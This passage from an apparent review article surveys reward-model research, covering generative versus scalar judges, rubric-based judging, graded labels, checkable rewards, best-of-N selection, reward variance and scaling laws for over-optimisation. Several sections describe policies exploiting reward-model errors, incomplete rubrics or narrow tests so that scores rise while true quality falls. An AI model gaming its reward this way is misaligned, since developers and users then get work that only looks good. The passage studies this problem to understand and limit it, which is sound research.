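The judges in this comparison differ in both method and training data. Skywork-V2 was trained on over a thousand times as many pairs as J1, so the generative judges used their data much more efficiently, though they mostly had larger base models. Training a generative judge on the same 26 million pairs would be a cleaner test. A smaller experiment in *RRC* supports the generative method. With the same 3-billion-parameter base and the same 40,500 labelled pairs, the generative model ranked answers significantly better than the scalar model on RM-Bench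 and JudgeBench. But only the generative model was also trained on the annotators' written explanations.

Written reasoning looks strongest on JudgeBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares its models on that test with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 that can be run with more or less reasoning effort. The Skywork model in this table is the experimental one, which was also trained on pairs with reversed labels.

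| JudgeBench category | Questions | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, high effort | Best Skywork-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 63.0% | 67.5% | 79.9% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 69.4% | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| Maths | 56 | 83.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Code | 42 | 83.3% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Average of the four categories | | 74.8% | 86.2% | 83.4% |

o3-mini's average is 2.8 points higher than the Skywork model's, but the average gives the 42 code questions as much weight as the 154 knowledge questions. Across all 350 questions, o3-mini got 283 right and the Skywork model got 286, which is effectively a tie.

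With more reasoning effort, o3-mini gained 20 points on reasoning and 17 on code, but fewer than 5 on knowledge. This is good evidence that longer written reasoning helps a model find errors it would miss in a shorter attempt, but helps little when the model lacks the facts.

The Skywork model's lead on knowledge is less certain than it looks. In Zhilin Wang's check for adaptation to the test's wording, this model lost 13.6 points on the knowledge questions, which brought it down to about o3-mini's level. The main Skywork model scored 76.6% on those questions and lost only 4.6 points, so scalar models probably still lead on knowledge.

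The Skywork paper lists J1's published JudgeBench score of 60.0% beside these figures, but that score is based on a stricter rule that counts a verdict only if it is right with the two answers in both orders. In a single order, J1 scored 68.9% or 72.6%, depending on which answer came first.

### What writing and voting cost

If two answers have 500 tokens each and the prompt is very short, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model processes about 1,000 tokens to score them. A 70-billion-parameter judge processes the same tokens and, if it writes as much as the smaller J1 judges did, generates about 500 more. Each token takes nearly nine times as much computation in the larger model, so one verdict takes about 13 times as much computation as the two scores. With 32 votes, it takes about 150 times as much.

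Using the judge to train a policy multiplies this compute, because the judge has to compare many answers to each prompt. In one method in *RRC*, it compares every new answer with a fixed set of reference answers, and the number of wins becomes the reward. With 16 new answers, 8 references and 8 votes per comparison, one prompt takes 1,024 written judgements, while a scalar model would need 16 scores.

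*RRC* found that adding more votes kept improving the policies, but each addition helped less. Eight or 16 reference answers gave most of the gain, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. The researchers suspect that such a large set contains many near-duplicates.

### Judging by written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions the deadline" or "contains no more than 100 words". The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes rubrics written by people, by another model, and by the judge itself. The judge can apply the criteria one by one or all together. Rubrics address a weakness of preference labels, which record the preferred answer but not the reason for the choice.

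Judging by a poor rubric can be less accurate than judging without one. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write a rubric for each prompt and then judge by it. Its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.4% to 78.0% on RewardBench. A language model sorted a sample of the failures by cause, attributing 34% to the lack of an important criterion and 24% to a rubric that was too rigid or misdirected. The model had written the rubrics without access to the answers, so it couldn't base the criteria on the differences between them.

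*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the criteria from the answers instead. A large teacher model examines both answers on the qualities relevant to the prompt and quotes the passages that support its findings. It then condenses the differences into a few criteria. The researchers keep a rubric only if the teacher reaches the original preference label using that rubric alone. They train a smaller model on the remaining examples to write such rubrics, and a second model uses them to judge answers.

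In one of their examples, the task is to write an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a short paragraph and the other a long formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the report for its depth, but it chose the paragraph when given a rubric that required a complete summary without unrequested headings.

The same untrained 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.4% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB without rubrics, 79.0% with rubrics learned from a teacher that wrote them in one step, and 85.8% with the full method. Improving the rubrics therefore raised the average more (6.8 points) than adding the simpler ones did (2.6 points).

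### Efficiency or a new plateau

CDRRM reached these scores with very few examples. Training the judge as well, on 3,000 examples, raised the average from 85.8% to 87.0%. The judge's accuracy improved clearly between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. The model that writes the rubrics levelled off even sooner. The average was 85.6% with 1,000 examples and 86.0% with 12,000, a gain of about 0.1 points per doubling.

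Liu, Yan and colleagues regard this as efficiency. In their account, clear criteria make the judge's task simple enough to need little training, and the base model already has most of the necessary skill. This plausibly explains the quick rise, but the flat stretch after it is still a plateau, since nearly seven times as many examples brought no further gain.

Disagreement among labellers is unlikely to explain it. A 14-billion-parameter version trained on the same number of examples averaged 88.3%, so a larger base model could still improve accuracy. The teacher may also limit the judge. The filter removes every rubric that doesn't lead the teacher to the right label, so pairs the teacher can't judge drop out of the training data, however many pairs the team starts with. Training with a stronger teacher, or on harder pairs labelled by specialists, would test this.

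The method needs few preference pairs, but it requires a teacher with 235 billion parameters to analyse them, and every later comparison needs a rubric as well as a judgement.

### The strongest generative judges of 2026

CDRRM's 14-billion-parameter version scored 92.8% on RewardBench and 87.6% on RM-Bench. Its developers call these results state of the art, but their table leaves out Skywork-V2, whose main model scored 96.4% and 92.8% on the same benchmarks.

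A difference in testing procedure could account for most of the 5-point gap between the two newer models on RM-Bench. Both papers also tested INF-ORM, the older scalar model, which scored 75.4% in the Skywork paper and 70.9% in *CDRRM*. On RewardBench, INF-ORM's scores in the two papers agree, so the newer scalar model's lead there is more trustworthy.

Yue and colleagues obtained an even stronger judge without training a network. They gave a language model 100 labelled cases from each area of a test, along with the judge's attempts at them. The model wrote several sets of general instructions on what to check first, which qualities take priority and how to handle special cases. They added the set that worked best on the 100 cases to the judge's prompt for the whole area, so the judge didn't need a new rubric for each question.

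The next table shows the effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 language model, in five of the six areas of RewardBench 2. The experiment did not include the sixth area, Ties, and the average for Skywork-V2 also excludes it.

| Area | V4-Flash alone | V4-Flash with instructions | Best Skywork-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1% | 84.4% | 87.9% |
| Precise instruction following | 45.0% | 76.1% | 67.8% |
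| Maths | 70.7% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 68.0% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Focus | 88.6% | 92.3% | 99.2% |
| Average | 68.3% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The two methods end up with almost equal scores. The generative judge's clearest lead is 8 points on precise instructions, where scalar models had remained weak despite curated data. This lead is not conclusive, because only 60 prompts in that area remained for testing.

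The largest gain was on safety, at 28 points. A few paragraphs of instructions can't have taught the network much about dangerous requests, so it had probably lacked the test's rule for which answer should win. This is much like the mismatch between forum votes and users' choices in *WorldPM*, and here 100 cases per area were enough to correct it. Instructions written for one area can lower accuracy in another. When Yue and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge use the Focus instructions on factuality questions, its accuracy fell by 11 points, or about a fifth.

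This method levelled off too. Accuracy fluctuated over repeated rounds of revision without a lasting rise. Trying more candidate instructions helped at first, but once there were many different ones, increasing the number of refined versions from 1 to 32 raised accuracy only from 69.95% to 70.18%.

### Graded labels

A much cheaper change keeps the scalar model and uses more of what labellers report. Many datasets record whether an answer was slightly better, better or significantly better, and ordinary Bradley–Terry training ignores this. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train the reward model to predict the grade. If $s$ is the gap between the two scores, the probability that the grade is no higher than a given level is

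$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\zeta_k - s)}}$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the boundary between that level and the next. The boundaries are learned along with the network, so nobody has to decide in advance how much larger a gap "significantly better" should require.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors on RewardBench items, down from 433 with ordinary training. The average gap on the pairs it got wrong fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gap is hard to interpret, because a loss function that shrinks all gaps would have the same effect without making the model a better judge. The category scores in the same paper imply more than 282 errors on the full test, so the two error counts are more useful for comparing the training methods than for measuring accuracy.

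The advantage over older ways of using grades was less consistent. On RewardBench, the Llama model averaged 84.3%, compared with 80.2% for the best older method. With two other base models trained on the same data, an older method scored 2 and 4 points higher. Afsharrad and colleagues' method mainly addresses a shortage of data, since each label carries more information, but it doesn't raise the noise ceiling. It takes little extra effort where datasets already contain grades.

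### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can replace the learned score. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or runs code on unit tests, which are sample inputs paired with their expected outputs. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) uses a typical rule: the policy receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise.

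Where answers can be checked against a known solution or a test, the argument about a ceiling on reward-model accuracy is largely irrelevant, because training doesn't depend on a supply of preference pairs, agreement between labellers or a reward model. The work is in preparing problems with reliable answers or tests, and in running the checks.

A response can pass a check and still have flaws the check doesn't test for. A sorting function that drops repeated numbers can pass ten tests if none of the test lists contain repeats. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses will earn the full reward a quarter of the time, however bad its reasoning. Neither check measures whether a person could follow the explanation or maintain the code.

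*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* tries to cover part of this gap by adding a second reward for the reasoning. The language model proposes criteria for a good solution. Each solution earns points for the criteria it meets, and these points are rescaled and combined with the reward for the final answer. The second reward brings back a judge that can be wrong. The survey of reward models for reasoning warns that policies may exploit incomplete rubrics, so a higher rubric score does not necessarily mean a better answer.

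Most requests to a chatbot have no known answer. A program can count the words in a condolence letter, but it can't tell whether the letter would comfort the person who receives it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* says that rule-based rewards in general often can't capture complex human preferences. J1 extends checkable answers to chat by training on pairs in which one answer has a planted flaw, but its accuracy on users' choices hardly changed. For requests without a known answer, developers still depend on a learned judge, whether it writes out its reasons or only gives a score.

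## Whether higher accuracy makes a better policy

The ceiling argument matters only if a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy, which depends on how developers use the scores. In best-of-N, more accurate reward models usually pick better answers. In reinforcement learning, very inaccurate reward models produce poor policies, but once a reward model is reasonably accurate, its score on a public test only weakly predicts how good the resulting policy will be.

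### How a more accurate model can pick a worse answer

Accuracy weights every pair equally, but best-of-N uses only the top-ranked answer. Suppose a policy writes six answers to a prompt and two reward models score them.

| Answer | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
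| 6 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Six answers form 15 pairs. Reward model A ranks 10 of the pairs correctly (67%) and reward model B ranks 9 (60%), so A is more likely to pick the better of two answers drawn at random from the six. But when each model picks one answer from all six, A picks the worst and B picks the best.

Best-of-N selects for errors like model A's, even though they may be rare. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one kind of terrible answer, which makes up 1% of what the policy writes, and ranks everything else correctly. It misranks only pairs with exactly one such answer, which are 2% of all pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. The chance that best-of-N returns a terrible answer is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 15% with 16 answers, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

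Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved a general result of this kind. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of pairs of the policy's own answers that the reward model misranks. They compared best-of-N with any better policy a developer might hope to match, judging each by how often its answers beat the original policy's. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short by at most

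$$N \varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon) + \text{a term that shrinks as } N \text{ grows}$$

Drawing more answers raises the chance of getting a very good one, but also the chance of getting one that the reward model overrates. Higher accuracy is useful because it lets a developer draw more answers before these errors outweigh the benefit.

As a safeguard, Sriraman and Block also propose choosing at random from a top-scoring fraction of the answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the example with 256 answers, choosing at random from the top 16 would return a terrible answer about 16% of the time instead of 92%.

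### The policy's own answers and the size of the gaps

The theorem's error rate applies to the policy's own answers, and accuracy on pairs from other sources can be a poor substitute. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* separates the two in an experiment that treats ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. ArmoRM labeled pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback and pairs written by the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers then trained five reward models on different mixtures of these pairs.

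For comparison, they also trained the policy directly on the true reward, and on an altered version of it that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. The table leaves out two of the five mixtures.

| Reward used to train the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
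| Reward model trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers only | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Of the five reward models, the most accurate on UltraFeedback was the worst at judging the policy's own answers.

The last column measures how far apart the scores of the policy's answers are. Scores that lie close together hardly change the policy in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt. Reward variance is the average squared distance from that average:

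$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x))^2\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Four equally likely answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.05. If the scores are 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking is the same but the variance is 400 times smaller.

The researchers proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance at the start of training. In the example, this minimum time is about seven times as long for the scores that are close together.

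Multiplying all the scores by 20 would restore the original gaps, so it makes sense to compare variances only after putting the reward models on a common scale, as the researchers did. Even on that scale, a reward model can have low variance if it separates good answers from bad ones that the policy would almost never write, but gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy does write.

The experiment confirmed this. The true reward with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first few passes through the prompts, one learned reward model even worked better than the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

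After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

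A further experiment trained policies from different model families with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4% to 90.9%. The reward model that raised true reward the most differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies learned to earn high scores from it, but those scores did not lead to higher true reward.

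In best-of-N, where only the ranking counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small its gaps.

### Evidence that accuracy helps

The largest study of best-of-N supports the usual view that higher accuracy makes a better policy. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and had each of 113 reward models choose one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Some of the reward models were very poor, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, and the correlation among the best ones may be weaker.

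The strength of the policy also matters. Malik and colleagues tried generating the 16 answers with stronger language models, but too many of the answers were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference and the results were less informative. As a policy improves at a task, it produces fewer wrong answers for a better reward model to avoid.

Human votes provide more direct evidence about preferences. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced PPE, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one of the others became the rejected answer. The researchers trained the copies on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which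 doesn't require a separate stage of reinforcement learning. They then put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons.

Accuracy on PPE's user choices predicted the votes best of all the measures tested, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted them less well. Whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots in the right order barely predicted the votes, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

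The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories. They suggest that a high average is not enough because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

This is the best evidence that accuracy matters to people who use the trained policy, but it is based on only nine reward models. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.77 from nine cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The differences between policies were also modest. The best scored 1216 on the Arena's scale and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the untrained policy's 1178, though within the margin of error.

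The conditions also favoured accuracy. Most of the training prompts came from the same pool of Chatbot Arena conversations as the test pairs, and Arena users cast the final votes. DPO in this experiment resembled best-of-N more than reinforcement learning, because it used only the reward model's choices and the policy wrote all its answers before training began. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that other training algorithms might need different qualities in a reward model.

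### Reinforcement learning and the reward model's origin

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models for reinforcement learning, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table compares four groups of reward models by the policies trained with them.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 score | Policy after reinforcement learning |
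|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and made the best choices in best-of-16. In reinforcement learning, however, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine reward models in the top row. Reducing the penalty for moving away from the original policy did not close the gap.

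Llama Instruct and Tulu both started from the same pretrained Llama model, so the reward model may need to share more with the policy than a pretrained starting point. The same study found that reward models slightly favour answers written by their own base model, but did not establish that this caused the poor results. The finding also rests on three reward models and one starting policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

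The preference data also affected policy quality. The reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning, produced weaker policies than several less accurate models trained on data that included Tulu.

Among the nine reward models in the top row, accuracy was almost unrelated to the policy's score. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6% on RewardBench 2, while the most accurate of the nine produced a policy that scored 59.8. The deliberately poor reward models produced worse policies. These scores are also on the high side, because Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each policy from any point in training, which hides any later decline.

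The nine policies may have scored close to the highest that this kind of training could achieve with the starting model on these tests. A policy trained by DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, about the same as each of the nine. A plateau in policy scores can therefore hide differences between reward models, as a saturated test can.

### Policies that stop improving

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, found a similar plateau on questions from StackExchange. They trained ten reward models and ten starting policies on different amounts of data, all from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and ran reinforcement learning with every combination. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers from 1 to 10. Better reward models generally produced better policies up to a certain accuracy, beyond which further improvement made no difference.

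To find out why, Lu and colleagues took pairs of answers from two of their policies and asked people which answer was better. Their best reward model disagreed with people on 35 to 40% of the pairs, although it did well on ordinary test pairs. They conclude that the reward model could not judge the policies' answers properly.

Some of this disagreement was probably unavoidable. A mismatch of 35 to 40% means an accuracy of 60 to 65%, similar to what good scalar models of the time achieved on choices by Chatbot Arena users, who often disagree with one another. But when the researchers removed the prompts on which people and the reward model disagreed and repeated the training, the policy improved significantly. At least some of the errors had therefore made the policy worse, and a reward model that was more accurate on those prompts could have helped.

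Another study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reports that higher accuracy can make the policy worse. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped training each kind of reward model at different points, which gave accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

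Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led the policies to overfit. On relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one, as the theory of reward variance predicts. On factuality, however, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less variable scores than the most accurate one, so variance doesn't explain all the results.

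The evidence for a paradox is weak. The researchers measured the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, so the measurements could easily have missed real differences in quality. And if most of the reward models in a comparison have middling accuracy, one of those will often come first by chance. The researchers also note that they used one dataset and one reward-model design.

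### Over-optimisation

The harm from a reward model's errors also depends on how hard the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Later, the policy increasingly produces answers that the reward model overrates, and true quality levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

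Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against those models. They then treated the gold model's scores as the policies' true quality, because collecting human judgements at every step would have been too expensive.

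They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning penalty, which compares how likely the new and old policies are to write an answer. The usual formula for best-of-N is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.0 for 8,192. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

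$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors take over. Both depend on the reward model.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4, and by a divergence of 55 the policy is no better than when it started. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20. But at a divergence of 1, both reward models give a gain of exactly 1. A short training run can make two reward models look equally good even though one would support much longer training.

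Gao and colleagues found that both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in proportion to its logarithm, so they could predict the true reward a policy would reach. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but were over-optimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty did not measurably raise true reward at a given divergence, although developers often use it to guard against over-optimisation.

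Avoiding a separate reward model does not remove overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

In the Pythia experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward while moving less far from the starting policy. Accuracy may therefore have little effect on how fast a policy improves but still determine how far a developer can train it without over-optimising.

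### How much a given number of comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clear law for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\Delta$ is the average true reward of the new policy's answers minus that of the original policy's answers.
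- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across possible answers.
- $K$ is the largest KL divergence from the original policy that the developer allows.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- $p$ is the probability that any given answer is suitable for a given prompt. It stands in for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

In the model, each possible answer has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. The original policy chooses among suitable answers without using their rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. The new policy can use the comparisons to choose.

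The proof derives two separate limits, and the smaller one applies. The limit from $K$ follows from a standard inequality about how much an average can change when a probability distribution moves by a given KL divergence. For any positive number $t$, it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

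The limit from the data starts with a count. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers suit the current prompt. Even if the comparisons revealed the best of these, the policy could gain no more than the largest reward among them. Let $Z$ be the amount by which that reward exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Replacing the maximum with a sum over all the suitable answers gives

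$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Since the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as the bound from $K$, and the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. The logarithm appears because the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly as the number of draws increases.

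The bound is also close to what a policy can achieve. Aouad and colleagues constructed an example in which the developer compares every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and the policy picks the best one available. When $K$ and the amount of data are large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound. Random errors in the labels don't change this result, but they increase the number of comparisons needed.

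With $p = 1$, the data limit is 5.16σ for 300,000 comparisons and 5.59σ for 3 million, so ten times as much data raises the limit by about 8%. Even this small gain requires that the policy be allowed to move far enough. With $K = 8$, the limit from $K$ is 4σ in both cases, and the extra comparisons do not raise it. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising $K$ in line with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

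### Testing the law with a simulated labeller

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter policy, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

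The square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak when the labels had no noise, and 95% to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of them. The fits had a free starting level and slope, so they tested the shape of the curve rather than the size of the limit.

A plain logarithm was hard to rule out. For the smallest reward model, it fitted almost as well as the square root of the logarithm on noiseless labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better on noisy ones. For the two larger models, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better on noiseless labels. The choice between the two makes a limited practical difference. Extending the data from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add 30% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 under the square root of the logarithm, and 37% under the plain logarithm.

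The experiment also differs from the theory in that the test answers were all new, while in the mathematical model comparisons provide no information about answers outside the training data. Real reward models generalise to new answers, and the theory represents this only through $p$. The good fit is therefore evidence that gains grow this slowly, but not that the proof correctly explains why. The team also added data by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the result may not hold for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

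A simulated labeller makes the experiment affordable, but it applies one fixed standard, while people differ in taste and make systematic mistakes. The labeller can also misjudge quality. If it and the smaller reward models overrate the same polished but false answer, choosing that answer counts as a gain. The experiment also did not train the policy. The team approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers among the 8,192 already drawn, so the policy could not develop new kinds of answers that exploit the reward model. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work.
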